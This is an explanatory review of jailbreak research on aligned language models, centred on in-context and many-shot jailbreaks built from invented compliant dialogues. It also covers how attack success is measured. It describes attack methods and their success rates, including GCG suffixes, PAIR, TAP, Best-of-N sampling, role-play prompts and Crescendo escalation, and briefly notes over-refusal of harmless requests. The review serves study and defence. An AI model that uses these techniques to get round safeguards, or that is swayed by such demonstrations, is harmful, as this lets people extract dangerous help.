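# In-context learning as a jailbreak and as a defence in aligned language models

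## Aligned models, jailbreaks and how attack success is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a reply by choosing one token after another. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to be helpful and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons or committing fraud. Researchers call a model with this extra training an aligned model. A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model give an answer its developers trained it not to give.

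Some jailbreaks place invented dialogues, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before a new harmful request. Language models pick up patterns from the text before their reply, so these examples can make the model more likely to comply. Dialogues in which the assistant refuses can have the opposite effect. Experiments since 2023 have measured both effects, mostly as the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. This percentage depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

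### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, some of it harmful. After pretraining, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

Developers then train the model further on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example requests with the replies they want, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable.

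The input to a chat model is one string of tokens, divided by special marker tokens into sections for different roles: *system* for the operator's standing instructions, *user* for the person typing, and *assistant* for the model's own replies. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes how training teaches the model to treat each role differently. System text appears in training only as instructions to obey, while user text may contain anything from typing errors to harmful requests. Assistant text in training is mostly the model's own output, and it follows the rules. A fake assistant turn that breaks the rules therefore shows the model bad behaviour in a role where it almost always saw good behaviour during training.

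### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A model given the pairs "bread, pain" and "cheese, fromage", then the word "apple", will probably continue with "pomme", although nobody has mentioned French or translation. Researchers first demonstrated the ability clearly in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and it also works for summarising, arithmetic and arbitrary invented tasks.

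Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, write it formally. Take *k* example inputs *x*₁ … *x*ₖ with their outputs *y*₁ … *y*ₖ, and put them in front of a new input:

[*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*_new]

If the model has picked up the mapping from *x* to *y*, it answers with the right *y*_new. Each pair is a demonstration, or shot. The context window, the most tokens the model can take in at once, limits how many demonstrations fit. The in-context attack uses a few demonstrations that pair harmful requests with compliant replies, many-shot jailbreaking uses dozens or hundreds of them, and the in-context defence pairs harmful requests with refusals.

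This sort of attack needs only black-box access, where the attacker can send text and read the reply. White-box access means having the model's weights and the gradients that show how a small change in the input would change the output. One widely used white-box attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses those gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when appended to the request, makes the model more likely to comply. Some commercial interfaces fall in between because they also return token probabilities, which matters for one of the measures below.

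### The requests

A jailbreak experiment starts from a list of requests that an aligned model should refuse. The most common list is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG in 2023. It has 520 requests, all written by a language model. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions and found others that hardly make sense. Many later studies use a subset of 50 with the near-duplicates removed, so each request accounts for two percentage points of the attack success rate.

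HarmBench, from 2024, is a more carefully designed successor. Its test set contains 400 requests sorted by subject and type. It includes plain requests, "contextual" requests that come with background text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted work. HarmBench also provides a classifier that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, which made it easier for different groups to score their results in the same way.

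The choice of test requests can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests for which the original study had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack. Those rates may overstate how unsafe the models were, because many of the requests were innocuous. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the ten requests in the category on political activities.

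### Who decides that an attack worked

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Having people read every reply would be the natural standard, but experiments produce thousands of replies, so researchers use programs to judge them. Three kinds are common. A keyword search, which takes the least computation, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. A classifier is a smaller model trained specifically to label replies. A judge model is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions.

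Searching for refusal phrases can count a useless reply as a successful attack, because the reply contains no refusal. Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 replies that four models had given to 17 jailbreaks, had five people rate each for harmfulness, and took the median rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the true score. Phrase search overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rank correlation between its ordering of the jailbreaks and the human one was −0.39, so the attacks it scored highest tended to be the ones people rated least harmful.

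Their explanation is that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse while removing its refusals. To separate the two effects, they tested 37 attacks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to remove, and on GPT-4o answering ordinary exam questions. In both tests, the attacks that suppressed the most refusals elsewhere tended to make the answers worse.

StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built in response, asks a language model whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

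(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so a refusal scores zero and so does fluent nonsense. Against the human ratings it overstated harmfulness by only 0.01 on average, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled; the average size of an error, in either direction, was 0.08. The HarmBench classifier did about as well.

Phrase search has not gone away, and the gap it opens can be enormous. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies by phrase search, by a trained classifier, and by a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Some of their results, as percentages of 50 AdvBench requests:

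| What Nguyen and colleagues tested | Phrase search | Classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, mean of three models | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| In-context attack on Vicuna-7B | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| No attack, one reply from Llama 2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack, 100 replies from Llama 2-7B | 100 | 80 | 50 |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under phrase search and last under the judge model. When the researchers read 50 replies selected from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A stricter-sounding method does not always give a lower figure. In the second row, the judge model counted slightly more successes than phrase search did, while the classifier counted almost none. By the judge model's count, Vicuna answered 24% of the same requests with no attack, so the 44% figure alone overstates what the demonstrations added.

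### How far the judges disagree

Better methods than phrase search also disagree, though by less. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement, because it gave eight evaluators the same replies. On 1,040 replies from two Llama models attacked with GCG, a human annotator counted success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, while the eight evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Agreement with the annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.81 for a judge model with written criteria.

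Two of the eight judges gave opposite results for which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier put attack success at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while the moderation service put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second gap is significant, and only narrowly. The cutoff for success also affected the rate. One judge graded replies from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as success but 1.3% when only 5s did.

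Some of this disagreement is plain error, as when the moderation service flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some of it reflects different definitions of harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story that nobody would believe. The story did what the request asked but could hardly hurt anyone, and the evaluators split on whether the attack had succeeded. Researchers rarely settle such questions in advance. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues' own human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth. Under all eight evaluators, a second attack, which tampers with the model's internals, beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points. Big gaps therefore survive a change of evaluator, but gaps of a few points may not.

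Studies of judges' overall accuracy seem to contradict each other. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators with human labels on 400 replies. The most accurate, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES breaks each request into sub-questions and grades the reply on each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, concluded that judges do little better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B with no attack, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time.

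The difference between the two samples explains much of this. The audit's labellers saw only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, and its main accuracy figures come from a subset with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless replies. That subset therefore contains no easy refusals, and every harmless reply in it is one that StrongREJECT misjudged. Any judge that makes similar mistakes will do badly on it. Mu's sample includes the refusals. It also comes from the group that designed JADES, which may favour that method, although JADES led on a second dataset too. The audit's percentages for harmful and harmless replies contradict its own counts, so the share of flagged replies that were false alarms is uncertain. It seems reasonable to conclude that good judges are right about most replies, but that a reply they flag is worth checking again, especially if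 the attack produced many replies before one was flagged.

### Why more attempts mean a higher rate

Papers usually report the share of *requests* that succeeded, and a request may count as a success if any one of many replies passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, and at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies per request and the 31% from a single reply, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

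The last two rows of the table above show the same effect without an attack. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when asked once. When each request was repeated 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them according to the judge model, and to about 42% according to an informal reading by the researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a different set of unaltered requests 50 times each on the same model and reached 83%. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. Attacks that get many attempts should at least beat simple repetition, but many papers do not check whether theirs do.

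Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. In Mu's main comparison, even the best evaluator wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed replies as successful attacks. If these errors occurred at random, a model that never complied would still show a success rate of about 95% after 50 attempts per request. In practice, the errors cluster on particular requests and clear refusals rarely trigger them, so the inflation is smaller, but it always favours the attacker.

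Errors can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose the true success rate is α, the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes, and it wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. For single attempts, the rate a paper can expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that each comply half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%. A judge's error rates need to be similar across the models and attacks being compared, which its overall accuracy does not establish.

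### Log-likelihood: seeing change before anything succeeds

A success rate is a poor instrument when attacks almost never work. Zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and a change from one in a million to one in ten thousand is invisible. For that reason several studies of demonstrations use negative log-likelihood instead. The researcher takes a harmful answer prepared in advance and, without having the model write anything, reads off the probability that the model assigns to exactly that answer. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the negative log-likelihood, and a lower value means a more likely answer. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, average it over many requests *q*\* and answers *a*\*, with *n* demonstrations in front:

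NLL = E[ −log P(*a*\* | *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *q*\*) ]

Suppose that adding demonstrations lowers an answer's negative log-likelihood from 12 to 9. The answer's probability rises about twentyfold, from about 6 in a million to about 120 in a million. Yet if success meant producing that answer, one pass through all 520 AdvBench requests would still probably yield no successes. The negative log-likelihood can therefore reveal a trend while the success rate is still zero. It also tends to change smoothly. Plotted against the number of shots with both axes logarithmic, it often falls along a nearly straight line, which researchers summarise by its intercept (the starting height) and slope (the rate of fall) and can extend to prompts longer than any they have tried.

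Negative log-likelihood measures only how likely one prepared wording of a harmful answer is. A model can give a harmful answer in other words, and it can keep refusing even as the prepared answer becomes more likely. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports such continued refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, where the negative log-likelihood fell steadily as shots accumulated but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. The model was set to always choose the most likely next token, so a refusal that was only slightly more likely than a harmful answer would appear every time. Kim, Lee and colleagues prefer success rates because, they say, log-likelihood tends to improve with longer context whatever the content. A fall in negative log-likelihood is therefore weak evidence of how high the success rate is.

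### The costs of a defence, and attackers who adapt

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Any test of a defence therefore also needs to measure how much the defence makes the model less useful, partly through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful. The OR-Bench test set contains harmless requests that sound alarming, which models often refuse by mistake, alongside requests that really are toxic. Ackerman and Panickssery drew 200 of each and checked the refusal rate on both, so that a model could not score well just by refusing more or refusing less.

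Evaluations of defences also measure how much usefulness the model loses. Wei and colleagues used MT-Bench, which tests conversation with open-ended questions and follow-ups graded by a judge model, and GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tasks that tests basic competence. Defences against harmful demonstrations need a further check, because a model that ignored examples in the prompt would be immune to the attack but much less useful. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for this with a small puzzle whose rule the model could work out only from examples.

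Measured attack success also depends on which attacks are tested. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Most published jailbreaks predate any given defence and were tuned to models without it. If such an attack now fails, the defence may have removed the weakness, or it may only have disrupted a detail that the attack relied on and that an attacker could quickly change. The failure alone is not enough to determine which happened.

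Ackerman and Panickssery give an example of a fairer test. In one of their defences, the company running the model deletes role markers from user input, so that a fake dialogue no longer looks like a real one. They confirmed that the original prompts worked less well, and also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about the deletion and had rewritten the prompt accordingly.

Souly and colleagues offer some evidence that testing a model with a single old attack can be misleading. In their 2024 tests, GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because the developers had trained those models against it. The newer models looked secure against GCG alone, but when the researchers counted the most effective of their 37 attacks for each request, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three models.

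## The main kinds of jailbreak since 2023

Jailbreak prompts can look like a scene from a play, a string of random characters, or an ordinary conversation. An influential account from 2023 traces them to two weaknesses in safety training. The account helps explain why such different prompts can have the same effect, and why training a model against one kind often leaves it open to others.

### Two weaknesses in safety training

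Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called the two weaknesses competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a model is trained to do several things, such as continue text in a likely way, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a prompt can make these conflict. Suppose a developer trains a film chatbot to give a spoiler warning before it describes an ending, and a user asks for the ending in exactly six words. A warning would break the word limit, so the chatbot cannot both follow the user's instruction and give the warning, and it may leave the warning out.

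Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. The film chatbot may have learned Welsh from the web, while every spoiler warning in its later training was in English. A user who asks in Welsh may then get the ending without a warning, because the model can answer questions in Welsh but was never trained to add warnings to those answers.

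Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested the account by building attacks from it. They tried 30 methods on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. One method, which gave GPT-4 instructions that conflicted with refusing, got harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When they reversed the instructions, the rate fell to zero, which is consistent with the competing-objectives explanation. To test mismatched generalisation, they wrote the requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely read, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The more capable model was more vulnerable here because it could understand inputs that its safety training apparently did not cover.

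Combinations of methods worked best, reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one method succeeded on each model. The explanation is less certain than these results because the companies had not published how they trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a prominent hypothesis.

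Many attacks exploit both weaknesses, so surveys usually sort attacks by method instead. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also includes original experiments, divides them into seven types. This section groups them into similar families.

### Role-play written by people

The early jailbreaks that spread online were mostly prompts written by hand, often asking the model to play a character without restrictions. They need only a chat window and a single query. How well they transfer between models depends on what each developer has trained against. In the 2023 tests, the most effective shared prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play, so this protection came with some over-refusal.

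Shared prompts are fairly easy to spot because many people paste the same wording. Xu and colleagues also found that hand-designed attacks tend to reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

### Text optimised with gradients

GCG, the white-box attack that adds a string of tokens to the request, does not search for a complete harmful answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had it search for a string that makes the model begin by agreeing, because a reply that begins that way usually continues that way. The quantity it tries to lower is a negative log-likelihood:

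−log P(agreeing opening | request + added string)

At each step, the gradients suggest which single-token changes might help. The program tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

Optimising the added string takes a great deal of computation, about 256,000 queries per request in one typical set-up. Zou and colleagues got 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open model Vicuna. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2% on Claude. In a later test with newer model versions, the rates were 57% on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude. The added string usually looks like gibberish, so a defender can look for text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

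### Search by a second language model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human prompt writer with a language model. In its method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge assesses whether the reply is harmful. If it is not, the attacker model uses the reply to write another prompt. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced a variant, TAP, in which the attacker model writes several versions of the prompt at each step and the program drops those that stray off topic or score poorly.

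Both methods need only black-box access. Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna and 48% with GPT-4, but on only 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average, but this excludes failed attacks and so understates how many queries it takes to attack a resistant model. Of the prompts that worked on GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Google's Gemini Pro, but none worked on Claude 2.

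PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag them. The sequence of queries is easier to detect, because one user keeps rewording a request that the model keeps refusing. A related method, Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), leaves no such sequence because it rewrites the request once, adding a persuasive justification, and doesn't use the target model's replies.

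### Repeated sampling

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to its appearance, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. It succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a single plain request had succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 500 attempts on three leading models, the random changes produced a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of resending the request unchanged.

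The method needs only black-box access, and it was cheap even in 2024. A run with 100 attempts per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on 50% of requests. Its successes are mostly due to chance, though. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they worked only about 20% of the time, so an attacker gains little that would transfer to another model. The obvious sign of an attack is the large number of near-identical requests.

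Hughes and colleagues also fitted a curve to the success rate after *N* attempts, with constants *a* and *b* for each model:

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

A law fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a simple law, so forecasts far beyond 10,000 attempts seem risky.

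### Gradual persuasion over many turns

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless general question and escalates step by step, with each message building on the model's last reply. The attack needs black-box access and a conversation, which either a person or a program can conduct. *AMT-X* (2026) cites an earlier study in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-turn attacks below 10%.

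In multi-turn jailbreaks, the direction of the conversation matters more than its length. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, on all four models tested, ordered escalation worked better than conversations of similar length that did not build towards the harmful request, which did about as well as asking directly. Because each message can look innocent by itself, the sign of an attack is in how the conversation develops. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to take in the whole dialogue.

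### Which families still work

The success rates above come from different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so they cannot be used to rank the families. Xu and colleagues used one procedure to run 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. This table shows one attack from each of five families. For the transfer column, they wrote prompts against one model and tried them on another. The token counts come from attacks on Llama 3 8B.

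| Attack | Mean success on ten models (%) | Lowest and highest (%) | Success after transfer (%) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (variations on human-written prompts) | 52 | 1 to 92.5 | 8 | 16,000 |
| LLM-Adaptive (search guided by token probabilities) | 58 | 0 to 99 | 43 | 444,000 |
| PAIR | 50 | 14 to 80 | 28 | 74,000 |
| Best-of-N | 18 | 3.5 to 42.5 | 4 | 29,000 |
| ActorBreaker (gradual, many turns) | 61 | 25 to 79.5 | 31 | 82,000 |

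Best-of-N does much worse here than in its own paper, but 29,000 tokens allow far fewer than 10,000 attempts. The ranges are more informative than the means. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on more than 90% of requests with six models and on 5% or fewer with the other four, as one would expect if only some developers had found a way to block it. The multi-turn attack succeeded on at least 25% of requests with every model. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training contains mostly short, single-turn exchanges, which would make the attack's success a case of mismatched generalisation.

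More recent tests show large differences between companies' models. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested 1,500 fixed prompt designs assembled from 67 known techniques (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They counted a design as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 500 designs an expert had chosen, 385 met this threshold on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 met it on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which they expect to work better against the most robust models.

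*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included such attacks in tests with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Claude Fable 5, while six fixed ways of disguising or reframing a request succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts, respectively. On the newer Claude Fable 5.1, TAP succeeded on 8.8% of requests, and PAP's success rate rose to 7.6%, from 0.4% on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the rise, but it seems clear that a new release is not always harder to jailbreak this way.

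One of Franco's six fixed methods was few-shot priming, which puts a few examples in the prompt. The study gives no separate figure for it, but all six methods together, with one attempt each per request, produced 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if few-shot priming had produced all of them, its success rate would be about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Short, fixed sets of examples therefore seem to do very little against these two models. Neither Franco nor Timm and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking or Crescendo-style persuasion, so their results don't show how well those methods work on the same models.

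Universal jailbreaks now take longer to find, but jailbreaking a more capable model may degrade its answers less. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%.

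### What sets demonstrations apart

Attacks by demonstration need only black-box access and a way to put an invented dialogue into the prompt. Wei and colleagues, who proposed the in-context attack, point out that an attacker can write the demonstrations once and reuse them for other requests and other models. Each attempt takes a single query, though a query with hundreds of demonstrations uses many tokens. Attackers can also combine demonstrations with other methods. When Hughes and colleagues added many-shot demonstrations to repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from 6,000 to 274.

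Wei and colleagues call their attack stealthy because its natural wording gets past perplexity filters. That seems too strong as a general description, because a filter that judges content could detect the harmful requests and compliant answers in the prompt. A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of these pairs.

The demonstration attack is harder to remove from the model itself. Ordinary users don't need GCG's strings of gibberish, and few send the same question thousands of times, so a company can block either with little effect on them. Gradual persuasion is harder to block because people want a model to build on earlier parts of a conversation. Demonstrations rely on in-context learning, which people also use when they show a model two invoices entered the way they like so that it will enter the third the same way. Harmful demonstrations have the same form, and their examples need not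 concern the same subject as the final request. A developer therefore has to teach the model to ignore some examples because of their content while still learning from the rest.

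## Harmful demonstrations as an attack, from a few to hundreds

The in-context attack and many-shot jailbreaking both place *k* demonstrations, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant reply, before the request the attacker wants answered. They differ only in *k*. Wei and colleagues tested *k* from 1 to 20 in 2023, on open models with context windows of only about 4,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues went up to 256 in 2024, after some context windows had grown to a million tokens or more. In both studies, a handful of demonstrations had almost no effect on how the strongest models answered harmful requests, but larger numbers often overcame their refusals.

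### Up to 20 demonstrations

Wei and colleagues attacked three open models of about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For the demonstrations, they picked 20 AdvBench requests at random and paired each with a harmful reply. They scored the results with both a phrase search and the HarmBench classifier, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. They ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the success rates. On AdvBench, the rates in per cent were:

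| Demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 |

A dash means that the prompt did not fit in the context window. Llama 2 had room for only ten demonstrations because its standard system message is long.

The number of demonstrations needed varied widely between models. Vicuna complied with nearly half the requests after five demonstrations, and its compliance rate was close to its maximum after ten. GPT-4 complied with 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after 20, so it would have seemed practically immune in an evaluation that stopped at five.

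A weakness of these figures is that the demonstrations came from the same list as the test requests, AdvBench. It contains many near-duplicates, so some test requests probably had a close match in the prompt, complete with a harmful answer. A later version of the study added tests on HarmBench, a separate list, where GPT-4 complied with 11% of requests without an attack, 12% with five demonstrations, 32% with ten and 65% with 20. That is a rise of 54 percentage points, compared with 81 on AdvBench. Close matches are less likely to explain this rise, although the two lists cover some of the same subjects.

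Wei and colleagues also used HarmBench to compare their attack with others. With as many demonstrations as each model could take, the in-context attack averaged 59.8% on five open models, against 58.8% for GCG and 42.6% for PAIR. The lead over GCG comes entirely from Llama 2, where the in-context attack reached 50% and GCG 33%. GCG did better on each of the other four models, by one to six points.

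A one-point difference in the averages is too small to rank the two attacks. Wei and colleagues ran their own attack but took the other rates from the benchmark's published results, so a small difference in set-up could explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two other jailbreaks.

On these models, a set of ready-made demonstrations seems to have done about as well as a gradient search that needs the model's weights. Each attempt took one query, not counting the work of preparing the demonstrations, for which Wei and colleagues used another attack. The advantage over other black-box methods on GPT-4 is large enough to take more seriously. The in-context attack reached a 65% success rate, compared with 43% for TAP, 39% for PAIR and 22% for GCG strings optimised on other models.

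### Hundreds of demonstrations

Anil and colleagues' study came from Anthropic and mainly targeted the company's own Claude 2.0. The researchers tested whether the attack could make a model comply with harmful requests in four categories, answer yes-or-no questions in ways that suggest traits such as psychopathy or narcissism, or respond to ordinary questions with insults.

For each test request, the researchers assembled the longest prompt and made shorter ones by removing demonstrations from the beginning. The final request therefore stayed the same as the number of demonstrations changed. A classifier that detects refusals then decided whether the attack had worked. For Claude 2.0, the success rates on harmful requests, in per cent, were:

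| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack fails completely with five demonstrations and works consistently with 256. This table supports the first claim, but "consistently" overstates the results for violence and hate, where Claude 2.0 still refused most requests after 205 demonstrations. The rates may also overstate how much usable harmful material the model produced, because the classifier detected only refusals.

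Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to their longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The increase slowed for discrimination, which gained only three points between 128 and 205 demonstrations, but the other three categories still rose by 10 to 22 points. The table therefore gives little indication of where the rates would have stopped rising.

Other behaviours took fewer demonstrations to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after about eight demonstrations, and in more than 90% after 256. The number required seems to depend on how strongly a model resists the behaviour, so a figure such as 128 or 256 is not a general threshold.

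Anil and colleagues also gave the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With about 128 demonstrations, these four models and Claude all gave the undesirable answer nearly every time. This is good evidence that the effect was not limited to one company's training. It is weaker evidence that the attack works for dangerous requests, because answering "yes" to a question about personality is very different from writing instructions for a crime. The four-category test above used only Claude 2.0.

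The plain form of the attack requires an interface that accepts invented earlier turns, which developer interfaces did but consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not. In Anthropic's April 2024 summary, Anil and colleagues reported that they had already briefed other AI developers and put some mitigations in place on Anthropic's systems. The measurements on Claude 2.0 are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would have worked on Anthropic's products once those mitigations were in place.

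### The power law

Success rates are nearly all zero below about eight demonstrations, so they reveal little about what the first few do. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer prepared in advance does change over that range. Anil and colleagues found that its average follows a power law:

NLL(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, and the other three quantities are constants that the researchers fit to the measurements.

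*C* sets the starting height of the curve. With one demonstration, *n*^(−*α*) equals 1 and the NLL is *C* + *K*. A model that initially assigns harmful answers a very low probability has a high *C*.

The exponent *α* sets how quickly further demonstrations take effect. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−*α*). If *α* is 0.5, a doubling reduces the term by about 29%, and halving the term takes four times as many demonstrations. Each added demonstration therefore still has an effect, though a smaller one than the demonstration before it.

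As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the NLL approaches *K* without going below it. If *K* is zero, the NLL approaches zero, so with enough demonstrations the prepared answer becomes almost certain.

When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log *C* − *α* log *n*

which is a straight line on a log-log plot. Its intercept is log *C* and its slope is −*α*. A positive *K* makes the line bend and level off.

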